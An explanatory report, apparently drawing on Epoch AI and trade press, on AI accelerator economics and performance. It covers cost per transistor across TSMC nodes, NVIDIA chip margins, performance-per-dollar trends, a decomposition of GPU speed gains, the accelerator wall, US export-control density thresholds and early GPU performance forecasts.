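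According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure a GB300 equals eight H200s, though its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak performance in mid-2026 but about 73 percent of its capacity for agents.

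Uncertainty about sales and the mix of hardware gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. The range does not account for the choice of workload or for errors in the performance model. Epoch AI found some sign of such errors when it checked the performance model against a real AI model, Kimi K3, on which the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

Even a large error of this kind would not reverse the finding. If the index overstated every Blackwell chip by a factor of two and no other chip, correcting it would remove half of Blackwell's 73 percent share and leave 63.5 percent of the 2026 total. Growth would then be somewhat more than 0.635 × 4.6, or 2.9-fold, because the correction would also reduce the 2025 total. This would still exceed the growth in 8-bit performance.

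Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next generation is also a smaller improvement. By the same index, a Rubin GPU is equivalent to about 2.2 GB300s.

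## Cost per transistor and performance per dollar

Cost per transistor measures the cost of manufacturing, while performance per dollar measures how much performance the buyer of a finished chip gets for the price. If one Rubin GPU can run as many agents as 2.2 GB300s, for example, it offers better performance per dollar only if it costs less than 2.2 times as much as one GB300. Since about 2012, cost per transistor has hardly improved, while performance per dollar has kept doubling about every two years.

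### From wafer price to transistor cost

TSMC charges its customers by the wafer, so a customer's cost for each working transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

NVIDIA's B200, for example, is made on a node in TSMC's N5 family, and Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on that node costs $17,000. Each of the chip's two dies covers about 800 square millimetres and holds 104 billion transistors. About 65 whole dies fit on a wafer, and Epoch's central estimate is that 60 percent of them work.

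| Step | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|
| Silicon alone, at $0.24 per mm² | $1.85 |
| Including the wasted edge of the wafer | $2.51 |
| Including faulty dies | $4.19 |

A working die therefore costs about $436. Across Epoch's yield range of 40 to 70 percent, the cost per billion transistors falls from $6.29 to $3.59. A small die on a similar wafer is much cheaper per transistor. WikiChip Fuse's hypothetical ten-billion-transistor chip would cost about $1.60 per billion on N5 at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, because it wastes less of the wafer and packs its transistors more tightly.

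### Are transistors cheaper on newer nodes?

At equal yield, the change in cost per transistor from one node to the next is

new cost / old cost = wafer price ratio / density gain

TSMC publishes no price list, so wafer prices come from analysts and leaks. Customers pay different prices depending on volume and contract. Epoch AI uses $17,500 per wafer for "5nm" (range $16,000 to $19,000) and $20,000 for "3nm" (range $17,000 to $22,000). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives $30,000 for N2.

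The "3nm" price is in dispute. TrendForce contrasts the usual $20,000 with a report from supply-chain sources of $25,000 to $27,000. The table shows the change in cost per transistor under each price, for a chip that mixes logic with other circuits. It uses WikiChip's density gain of 1.27 from N5 to N3E and TSMC's gain of 1.15 from N3E to N2:

| Step | "3nm" wafer at $20,000 | "3nm" wafer at $25,000–27,000 |
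|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | −10% | +12% to +21% |
| N3E to N2 | +30% | −3% to +4% |
| N5 to N2 | +17% | +17% |

An EE Times article reprinted by Design & Reuse used the lower price and concluded that N2 would be the first major node to raise the cost per transistor. With the higher price, the first increase comes one node earlier. Either way, a transistor costs more on N2 than on N5, although the difference for pure logic is only about 4 percent.

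A16 could raise the cost per transistor even more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* repeats a rumour of $45,000 per wafer. That is 50 percent more than N2 for a density gain of 7 to 10 percent, so each transistor would cost 36 to 40 percent more. Customers would be paying for better power delivery.

### The dispute over 28nm

Others think transistors stopped getting cheaper much earlier. A 2014 blog post on Design & Reuse called "28nm" the last node of Moore's law, because later nodes would make transistors smaller but not cheaper. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of MonolithIC 3D, took this position in 2014 and still holds it. His company develops 3D chips, an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

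Or-Bach's view gained support in 2023, when Google's Milind Shah said at a conference that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". Each generation had previously cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah compared the cost of 100 million logic gates on each node since 2012. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim and notes that, if it is right, "5nm" and "3nm" transistors cost slightly more than "28nm" ones.

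Several versions of this argument rely on International Business Strategies (IBS), the consultancy that also supplied Asterisk's figures. Asterisk's figures show the cost rising after 2011, to $2.16 at "3nm", presumably for 100 million gates. In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, also written for MonolithIC 3D, Sekar (2016) cited an IBS table as confirmation of the company's earlier claim.

In a 2015 talk summarised in *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), Greg Yeric of Arm objected that every graph of rising costs came from a single IBS report, which was a model. He said that forecasters had often announced the end of Moore's law from early data on a new node, before volume production had improved its yield. Higher volume also spreads the fixed cost of designing a chip and making its masks over more units. In Yeric's graphs, the cost per transistor kept falling for a product that sells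 100 million units but was much flatter for one that sells 300,000. The 28nm claim could therefore be true of a specialised chip but not of a phone processor.

Intel also disagreed. William Holt, who ran its manufacturing group, acknowledged in a 2016 conference paper, *Moore's law*, that the cost per unit area was rising faster than before, but argued that density had risen faster still, which kept the cost per transistor on its historical trend. This is possible, since Intel's step from "22nm" to "14nm" raised density 2.7-fold, which would have halved the cost per transistor even if the cost per square millimetre had risen 35 percent. But Intel kept its wafer costs secret, so outsiders could not check the claim.

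Wafer prices give a rough estimate of how much the price of a transistor has fallen. TechSpot puts a "28nm" wafer at about $3,000 in 2014, so the reported price of an N2 wafer is ten times as high. Logic density rose at least 14-fold from Intel's "22nm" node to N2, and by more from TSMC's "28nm" node, which was less dense than Intel's. The price of a logic transistor therefore fell by at least 30 percent in about 12 years, or 3 percent a year. If density had doubled every two years at a constant wafer price, the price of a transistor would have fallen 29 percent a year.

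"Flat" is thus close to the truth, but these prices show a small decline in the cost of a logic transistor since "28nm" and do not support the stronger claim that it has risen. Lower yields on N2 than on the mature "28nm" node could cancel that decline, and chips with a lot of SRAM or analog circuits gained less density.

### What the price of a chip includes

Performance per dollar is a chip's operations per second divided by its price, and very little of that price pays for transistors. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost. The table adds the cost of two working dies from the example above:

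| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Two processor dies | about $870 | 14% |
| Failed packages, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $1,530 | 24% |

Epoch estimates NVIDIA's gross margin on the chip at about 80 percent. Gross margin is the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, so

price = manufacturing cost / (1 − margin)

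and a cost of $6,400 implies a price of $32,000. The processor dies account for less than 3 percent of that. If TSMC halved its wafer price and NVIDIA passed on the saving, the buyer would pay about 1.4 percent less. If NVIDIA instead accepted a margin of 60 percent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double, with no change to the chip.

Such margins reflect demand and weak competition. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 at more than 85 percent. NVIDIA's actual margin on Blackwell is probably below 80 percent, because it sells most of the chips inside larger assemblies with lower margins.

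Memory prices affect the cost of AI chips more than wafer prices do. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the share of logic dies stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Memory prices have kept rising. NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？* reports that Apple accepted quotes for early 2027 30 to 40 percent above those for the third quarter of 2026. Those quotes are for phone memory, but a 35 percent rise in HBM prices would add about $1,000 to the cost of making a B200. At an 80 percent margin, the chip's price would rise by $5,000 and its performance per dollar would fall by 14 percent.

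Performance per dollar also depends on whether the user buys the chip, rents it or builds a data centre around it. The purchase price covers only the accelerator. Hourly rent also covers the server, electricity, building, financing and the cloud company's profit, and it can change with demand throughout the chip's life. The cost of a whole data centre includes networking and cooling, which do not necessarily become cheaper when chips do. If those other costs grow with performance, doubling the chip's performance per dollar less than doubles the whole site's.

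### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combined sales and prices for 24 AI chips. For each quarter it used TPP, the measure from the export rules, to calculate

performance per dollar = total TPP of the chips sold / total spending on them

The average weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending, so a bargain that few people buy barely affects it. Epoch converted all prices to 2025 dollars.

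The average rose 49 percent a year (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent) from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, it rose 45 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49 percent in November 2026.

Growth was far from steady, as averages calculated from Epoch's quarterly data show. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price:

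| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024 the average grew only 6 percent a year, because most buyers were still paying for H100s. It then grew at close to 100 percent a year as spending moved to Blackwell. A single annual rate describes neither period, and it is hard to predict how often such jumps will come because the data include only one.

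Part of the jump comes from number formats with fewer bits. Epoch AI scores the B300 at 2.33 and the B200 at 1.76, and the B300's score matches its speed in FP4. In FP16 the B300 is no faster than the B200, yet it is listed at $43,000 instead of $37,000. Scored in FP16, the B300 would get about 1.5, making it a worse purchase than the B200. Refitting the trend with that score lowers the growth rate from 49 to about 40 percent a year.

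### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

Google's TPU v6e, at 5.88, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 4.38, have the best scores in the data. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,000 for each chip. Its prices for NVIDIA's chips, however, include NVIDIA's margin. An outside customer could not have bought a TPU for $4,000, and anyone who rents one also pays Google's margin.

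If NVIDIA were treated the same way, with the B200 counted at its manufacturing cost of $6,400 instead of its price of $37,000, the B200 would score about 10 and the ranking would reverse. This comparison slightly favours NVIDIA, because the $4,000 for a TPU includes the profit of Google's partners. Still, most of the apparent advantage of the Google and Amazon chips comes from not paying NVIDIA's margin, which is a real saving for the two companies, rather than from cheaper manufacturing.

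Running costs also narrow the gap. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and each chip runs at its TDP for five years, a 500-watt Trainium2 would use $1,750 of electricity, or 44 percent of its purchase price, while a 1,400-watt B300 would use $4,900, or 11 percent. Trainium2 offers 1.9 times the B300's performance per dollar on purchase price alone, but about 1.5 times with electricity included.

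### Comparison with longer trends

Longer studies count each chip model once, regardless of how many units were sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues divided the peak speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs by their launch prices. From 2007 to 2025, FP16 speed grew 62 percent a year and launch prices rose 15 percent a year, so performance per dollar rose 41 percent a year (1.62 / 1.15 ≈ 1.41).

Epoch AI found in 2022 that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs of all kinds, including those for games. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

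| Estimate | Period | Chips | Performance counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022) | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |

Differences in method are large enough to explain the apparent acceleration in these rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a rate of only 31 percent in FP32, close to Epoch's older figure, and 50 percent in FP16 with sparsity. Their 41 percent, which includes the one-time jump to tensor cores, lies within the interval of Epoch's new estimate.

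All three estimates measure arithmetic performance. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose only 8 percent a year in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, doubling about every nine years. The bandwidth rate is the relevant one for a program that spends its time waiting for memory.

### What prices can reveal about manufacturing

A product's price sets an upper limit on its cost, because companies rarely sell at a loss for long. If margins stay constant, prices follow the same trend as costs. But prices are a poor guide to costs when the margin is around 80 percent and can change from one generation to the next.

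Performance per dollar can rise without a new manufacturing generation. Epoch's score for the same H100 chip rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025 because Epoch lowered the price it assumed for the chip from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the value of the dollar. Blackwell then raised the average further, with dies made on the same N5 family of nodes as the H100's.

Over a longer period, better manufacturing accounts for a small part of the gain in performance per dollar. Epoch calculates that the B300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 for 5.5 times the price, a 37-fold improvement per dollar. It has 13.6 times as many transistors, so a dollar buys about 2.5 times as many. The remaining factor of about 15 is performance per transistor, which comes from design and from using numbers with fewer bits. The factor of 2.5 may also reflect a change in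 NVIDIA's margin over those nine years.

Wafer prices can mislead in the other direction. NOWnews relays a report that TSMC will charge 3 to 6 percent more from January 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the increase at 5 to 10 percent for advanced nodes, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) describes larger increases in the wider industry. TSMC does not comment on prices. If the reports are right, buyers will pay more for a transistor on an existing node in January 2027 than in December 2026, even if the factory makes it on the same machines with the same yield.

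## Separating density gains from larger and more power-hungry chips

Performance per dollar does not show whether a faster chip has better transistors or simply more silicon and more power. An identity separates the sources of its speed:

performance = die area × transistors per unit area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock rate

The units cancel, so the identity holds for every chip by definition. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 814 square millimetres of silicon with 98 million transistors per square millimetre, or 80 billion in all. Its tensor cores complete about 540,000 FP16 operations per clock cycle, one for every 148,000 transistors. At 1.83 gigahertz, this gives the chip's peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

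### Turning the factors into shares

Because the factors multiply, how much of a gain seems to come from each depends on which is counted first. Suppose a new chip has twice the area of the old one and 1.5 times the density, so it is three times as fast. If area is counted first, it raises speed from 1 to 2 and density raises it from 2 to 3, so each seems to contribute half the increase. If density is counted first, it adds only 0.5 and area adds 1.5.

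Logarithms give the same answer in either order, because they turn the product into a sum:

ln 3 = ln 2 + ln 1.5

share of a factor = ln(factor) / ln(total gain)

Area then accounts for 63 percent of the gain and density for 37 percent. This is the same as counting doublings, the method used earlier for Moore's 1975 figures. If a factor fell, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100 percent.

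### From the A100 to Rubin

The table applies the identity to four generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The areas of the two newest are estimates, so their densities are too, and Rubin's TDP comes from unofficial reports. All FP16 figures exclude sparsity.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area, mm² | 826 | 814 | 1,600 (est.) | 1,650 (est.) | 0.99× | 1.97× | 1.03× |
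| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 | 1.48× | 2.60× | 1.62× |
| Density, MTr/mm² | 65 | 98 | 130 (est.) | 204 (est.) | 1.50× | 1.32× | 1.57× |
| Peak FP16, TFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 3.17× | 2.28× | 1.78× |
| TFLOP/s per billion transistors | 5.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 2.14× | 0.88× | 1.10× |
| TFLOP/s per mm² | 0.38 | 1.2 | 1.4 (est.) | 2.4 (est.) | 3.22× | 1.16× | 1.72× |
| TDP, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,800–2,300 (reported) | 1.75× | 1.43× | 1.8–2.3× |

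TFLOP/s per billion transistors combines the last two factors of the identity, since NVIDIA does not publish a tensor-core clock for every chip. The shares are:

| Share of the FP16 gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | −1% | 82% | 5% | 27% |
| Density | 35% | 34% | 78% | 45% |
| Speed per transistor | 66% | −16% | 17% | 28% |

The H100's die is slightly smaller than the A100's, so area contributed nothing to its threefold gain in operations per second. Density rose 1.50-fold, close to the 1.52-fold increase calculated from cell dimensions for the move from TSMC's N7 process to N5. Speed per transistor contributed more, because the clock rate rose from 1.41 to 1.83 gigahertz, a factor of 1.30, and operations per transistor per cycle rose by a factor of 1.65. Part of that 1.65, a factor of 1.09, comes from NVIDIA enabling a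 larger share of the blocks on the die (132 of 144 on the H100, compared with 108 of 128 on the A100) rather than from better design.

The B200's 2.28-fold gain, by contrast, came mostly from a second die, and performance per square millimetre rose only 16 percent. The chip did less FP16 work per transistor than the H100, probably in part because NVIDIA used some transistors for FP4 arithmetic and the link between the dies. A forecast of performance per wafer has to adjust for die size, as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* does.

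Rubin again has two dies of nearly the maximum size, so most of its gain had to come from density. An error in the estimate of its area would change the split between area and density, but not speed per transistor.

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors grew 4.2-fold and FP16 speed 4.0-fold, so four years of design work did not raise FP16 speed per transistor. Speed per transistor did rise with shorter number formats. Rubin's FP4 peak of 35,000 TFLOP/s is nearly 18 times the H100's 8-bit peak, and the growth in transistors accounts for a factor of 4.2. The remaining factor of about 4.2 combines the switch to shorter numbers with hardware built for them, so a comparison across formats needs an additional factor for the number of bits.

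### Why power is not a fifth factor

Power does not appear in the identity, even though Rubin may draw more than five times as much as the A100. Multiplying by TDP would count the same gain twice, because a larger die and a faster clock are what use the extra power. TDP instead limits the product of the four factors:

highest sustained performance = TDP / energy per operation

A designer who doubles the number of transistors has to halve the energy each operation takes, slow the clock or raise the TDP. NVIDIA rates the B200 at 2,250 TFLOP/s at 1,000 watts and 2,500 TFLOP/s at 1,200 watts with the same silicon, so 20 percent more power gives 11 percent more speed. In the table of shares, that increase would appear as a gain in speed per transistor.

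The power equation gives another way to divide the same gain. FP16 speed rose 12.8-fold from the A100 to Rubin. TDP rose by a factor of 4.5 to 5.75, depending on which report about Rubin is right, and operations per joule rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8. Higher power therefore accounts for 59 to 69 percent of the gain. This is consistent with the 45 percent for density because each calculation divides the whole gain in a different way, so the two sets of shares can't be added together.

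### What 4,000 products show

Sun and colleagues studied why GPUs had become faster, using a much larger sample of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had released since 2000. They named clock frequency as the most important cause, but die size and TDP also contributed. GPU clocks had tripled from about 600 to 1,800 megahertz, while the TDP of the largest models had doubled from about 150 to 300 watts. The biggest jump in frequency came in 2016, when NVIDIA's GTX 1080 reached 1,733 megahertz, up from 1,216 for the GTX 980.

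The identity does not support their ranking. The fastest GPUs in their data reached 16 TFLOP/s in FP32, about 46 times the speed of NVIDIA's C870 from 2007. On a log scale, a threefold rise in frequency accounts for only 29 percent of that gain. They compared performance with frequency, TDP and die size, but not with transistor density, which they treat elsewhere in the paper as the main reason for rising transistor counts.

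The gain from the C870 to the V100 of 2017, using ordinary cores only, divides as follows:

| Factor | C870 | V100 | Ratio | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 484 mm² | 815 mm² | 1.7× | 14% |
| Density | 1.4 MTr/mm² | 25.9 MTr/mm² | 18× | 76% |
| FP32 operations per cycle per million transistors | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.3× | 7% |
| Clock rate | 1.35 GHz | 1.53 GHz | 1.1× | 3% |

The clock contributes so little partly because the C870 already ran its arithmetic units at 1.35 gigahertz, though most of its other circuits ran at about 600 megahertz. A database that lists the slower clock overstates how much the arithmetic clock later increased. For these two chips, density was by far the largest source of the gain.

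### The accelerator wall

A more systematic separation comes from Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They wanted to know how much specialised chips had improved through better design and how much through better transistors. Their measure of design is the "chip specialization return":

specialization return = measured gain / gain expected from the physical chip

To calculate the expected gain, they built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It uses a chip's process node, die area or transistor count, clock rate and TDP to estimate how many transistors the chip has and how many its power budget allows it to use. The model covers the area, density and clock rate terms of the identity, and the specialization return is roughly what remains.

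In this model, an 800-square-millimetre "5nm" chip would have about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25-square-millimetre "45nm" chip if power were unlimited, but about 300 times with a budget of 800 watts.

They applied the model to four kinds of chip. The last column gives their projection of how much further performance could rise by the end of transistor scaling, which they expected at "5nm":

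| Task | Total gain in performance | Part due to design | Further gain projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips | 3–130× |
| Five tests from three video games on GPUs, 2011–2017 | 4.2–5.9× | 0.95–1.4× | 1.4–2.5× |
| Image recognition on reconfigurable chips | up to 24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |

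For Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation, physical improvements accounted for a factor of 307, or 92 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The move from CPUs to dedicated chips greatly improved the design, but later chips improved it little further. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that specialization delivers a large gain once, after which designers run out of better ways to arrange the same calculation. When transistors stop improving, performance reaches a limit they call the "accelerator wall".

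They described this as a paradox in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. A task suits a dedicated chip if it is stable, well understood and easy to run in parallel, but engineers also find the best design soonest for such tasks. Deep learning chips were still improving through better design in 2019 because the algorithms were new.

The projected range for each task comes from two curves fitted to the best existing chips. In one, performance rises in proportion to physical capability, and in the other it rises with the logarithm of that capability. The two results differ 40-fold for video decoding, so the wall's position was very uncertain even if the theory was right.

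Later GPUs have passed all the physical limits in the projection for graphics: a die of 815 square millimetres, 345 watts, 1.5 gigahertz and a final node of "5nm". The model's estimate of transistor counts was close at "5nm", giving about 106 billion for a die the size of the H100's, while each die of the B200 has 104 billion. At "3nm" it gives about 260 billion for one of Rubin's dies, which has 168 billion. The formula treats the node's name as a length, so exaggerated names inflate its estimates.

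The model's power limit was too strict. For nodes from "10nm" to "5nm", it allows a 700-watt chip about 30 billion transistors at one gigahertz, or 16 billion at the H100's clock rate, but the H100 has 80 billion. The comparison is rough because a chip does not switch every transistor in every cycle or hold its top clock rate indefinitely. Even at half the clock rate, though, the H100 would have more than twice as many transistors as the limit allows.

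The central claim, that performance gains depend on transistors, has held up better than the forecast of when transistor gains would run out. Between the V100 and Rubin, FP16 speed on tensor cores rose 32-fold while the number of transistors rose 16-fold, which accounts for 80 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Speed per transistor doubled once, with the H100, and has been flat since. The tensor core itself fits the pattern of a large one-time gain. From the P100 to the V100, FP16 speed rose 6.6-fold with only 1.4 times as many transistors, so by the same measure about 83 percent of that gain came from speed per transistor.

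*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* is a later forecast by Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) in which chip area, rather than power, is the main limit. It models accelerators over the next eight nodes, from "3nm" to one it calls A1.8. To keep performance rising as it has in the past, chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold, or about 73 percent with each node, and manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. A die that starts at 814 square millimetres would grow to nearly 64,000, most of the area of a 300-millimetre wafer.

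They found that stacking a limited number of layers could supply some of this area and that liquid cooling could keep all of it running, contrary to the dark-silicon forecasts. They also recommended less specialization. If one reconfigurable block can do the work of several fixed ones that are rarely active together, the chip needs less silicon. This reverses the earlier reasoning that transistors were plentiful enough to leave specialized blocks idle.

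### Are the factors independent?

The shares divide a gain arithmetically, but they do not show what the gain would have been without one of the factors, because density affects the other three. A denser node usually has faster transistors, which allow a higher clock, and uses less energy per operation, so more circuits can run within the same TDP. The extra density also lets designers add circuits that would not otherwise fit.

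It would take about 13 A100s to match Rubin's FP16 peak, with a total of 10,700 square millimetres of silicon and a combined TDP of 5,200 watts. Even without memory, their dies would cover more than twice the area of TSMC's largest current package. NVIDIA could not have built Rubin as one product without better manufacturing, so density's 45 percent share understates how much the chip depends on density.

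Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same interaction when they simulated different accelerator designs for 16 applications at nodes from "45nm" to "5nm". For an image-processing filter, adding parallel circuits eventually stopped helping, but performance could still improve on the newer nodes because faster circuits let the designer fit more steps into one clock cycle. The same design change therefore helped more on a newer node. Across the applications, parallel circuits, which also need transistors, contributed the most to speed.

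But some design gains needed hardly any extra density, so not every design gain is really a gain from manufacturing. NVIDIA introduced the tensor core on a die only 3 percent denser than its predecessor. The B200 performs 59 percent more FP16 operations per joule than the H100, although both use nodes from the N5 family.

One way to handle the overlap is to give a range. For the step from the A100 to the H100, density alone accounts for 35 percent of the gain. If the new node is also credited with the entire rise in clock rate, its share is 58 percent. The remaining 42 percent comes from more operations per transistor per cycle, minus the effect of a slightly smaller die. Part of this may also have depended on having more transistors to arrange.

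### Performance density in export rules

United States export controls use a related ratio to recognise advanced chips:

performance density = TPP / die area

The original October 2022 rules covered only chips with fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA developed the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links. That was enough to cover both chips, since both have a TPP above the existing threshold of 4,800, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new density threshold to capture them.

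With the density threshold, the government wanted to prevent a different workaround, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (National Law Review, 2023). If a manufacturer divides a chip into eight equal parts, each part has an eighth of the TPP and an eighth of the area, so its performance density stays the same.

According to CSET, the Georgetown policy group that also wrote *AI Chips*, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600. On its own, this would have caught older data-centre chips and gaming chips that they had no wish to control. Area separates a small modern chip from a large old one with the same total performance. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds are:

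| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Eligible for a lighter procedure | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Eligible for a lighter procedure | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Whether an exporter needs the licence also depends on the destination and the customer. Other chips, such as those made only for gaming, fall under a lighter procedure if their TPP is at least 4,800. Below that, these controls don't apply to them. Under the lighter procedure, an exporter to China notifies the government at least 25 days before shipping.

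A manufacturer could try to lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon. The rules prevent the easiest way of doing this by counting only the area of logic dies with FinFETs or newer transistors, which usually means "16nm" and below. This area includes caches on those dies but not separate stacks of memory. Combining several weak chips on one circuit board does not help either, because the exporter has to calculate both measures for the whole board.

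Diluting a chip with advanced silicon remains possible but is expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes both procedures only if its area is more than 750 square millimetres. Just under 4,800, it would need more than 3,000. NVIDIA's H20 uses the 814-square-millimetre die of the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled:

| GPU | TPP | Performance density | Transistor density |
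|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 65 MTr/mm² |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 98 MTr/mm² |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 98 MTr/mm² |
| B200 | 36,000 | 23 (est.) | 130 MTr/mm² (est.) |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 (est.) | 204 MTr/mm² (est.) |

The H20 stays just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Its transistors are as dense as the H100's, but its performance density is less than a sixth as high. Performance density is therefore a poor measure of manufacturing technology, because it combines transistor density with design, clock rate and the bit length of the numbers. Rubin's figure is so high partly because its TPP is highest in FP4.

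Even so, the threshold made it costly to replace a restricted chip with many weaker ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. A buyer limited to H20s could still reach the same total TPP but would pay about five times as much for the chips.

Chip factories cannot easily calculate TPP from a customer's design file, so under the 2023 rule they should investigate if a product for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The transistor count is only a warning sign, because it does not measure how fast the product will be. A January 2025 rule made an estimated count part of a formal test. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, one way a factory can overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted is to attest that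 its "aggregated approximated transistor count" is below a set limit.

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips the controls cover, but the two main changes of 2026 do not use die area. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to U.S. customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips.

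The other change restricts remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule in force since November 19, 2026, and lists no change to the density thresholds. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this total includes capacity spread across linked data centres. Regulators can detect a divided chip without using its area if they can add up performance where customers use it.

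The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. About 86 Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one 72-GPU rack, would also reach it.

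## How forecasts of computing performance use these metrics

A forecast of computing performance extends one or two of these measures into the future and ignores the others or holds them fixed. Forecasters have started from transistor size, performance per square millimetre or performance per dollar. Several of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with the chips that manufacturers later sold.

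### A plateau set by transistor size

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how fast GPUs could become once transistors stop shrinking. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Starting from 21 candidate features, they kept two: the number of cores and the "process size", which is the number of nanometres in the node's name. Their fitted equation for peak FP32 speed on ordinary cores is

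log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

In the equation, doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by 1.89, while halving the process size multiplies it by only 1.32 if the number of cores stays the same. Most of the modeled benefit of smaller transistors therefore comes from the extra cores that fit on a denser chip.

Each feature then follows its historical trend until it reaches a limit:

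process size = the larger of (trend value) and (smallest possible size)

cores = the smaller of (trend value) and (transistors on the chip / fewest transistors per core)

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used a range of values for the smallest possible process size, with a median of 1.5 nanometres and a minimum near 0.7 nanometres, the width of the fin in an experimental transistor from 2020. They used values for the fewest transistors per core around the historical minimum of 600,000 and the minimum of about 2.4 million among machine-learning GPUs.

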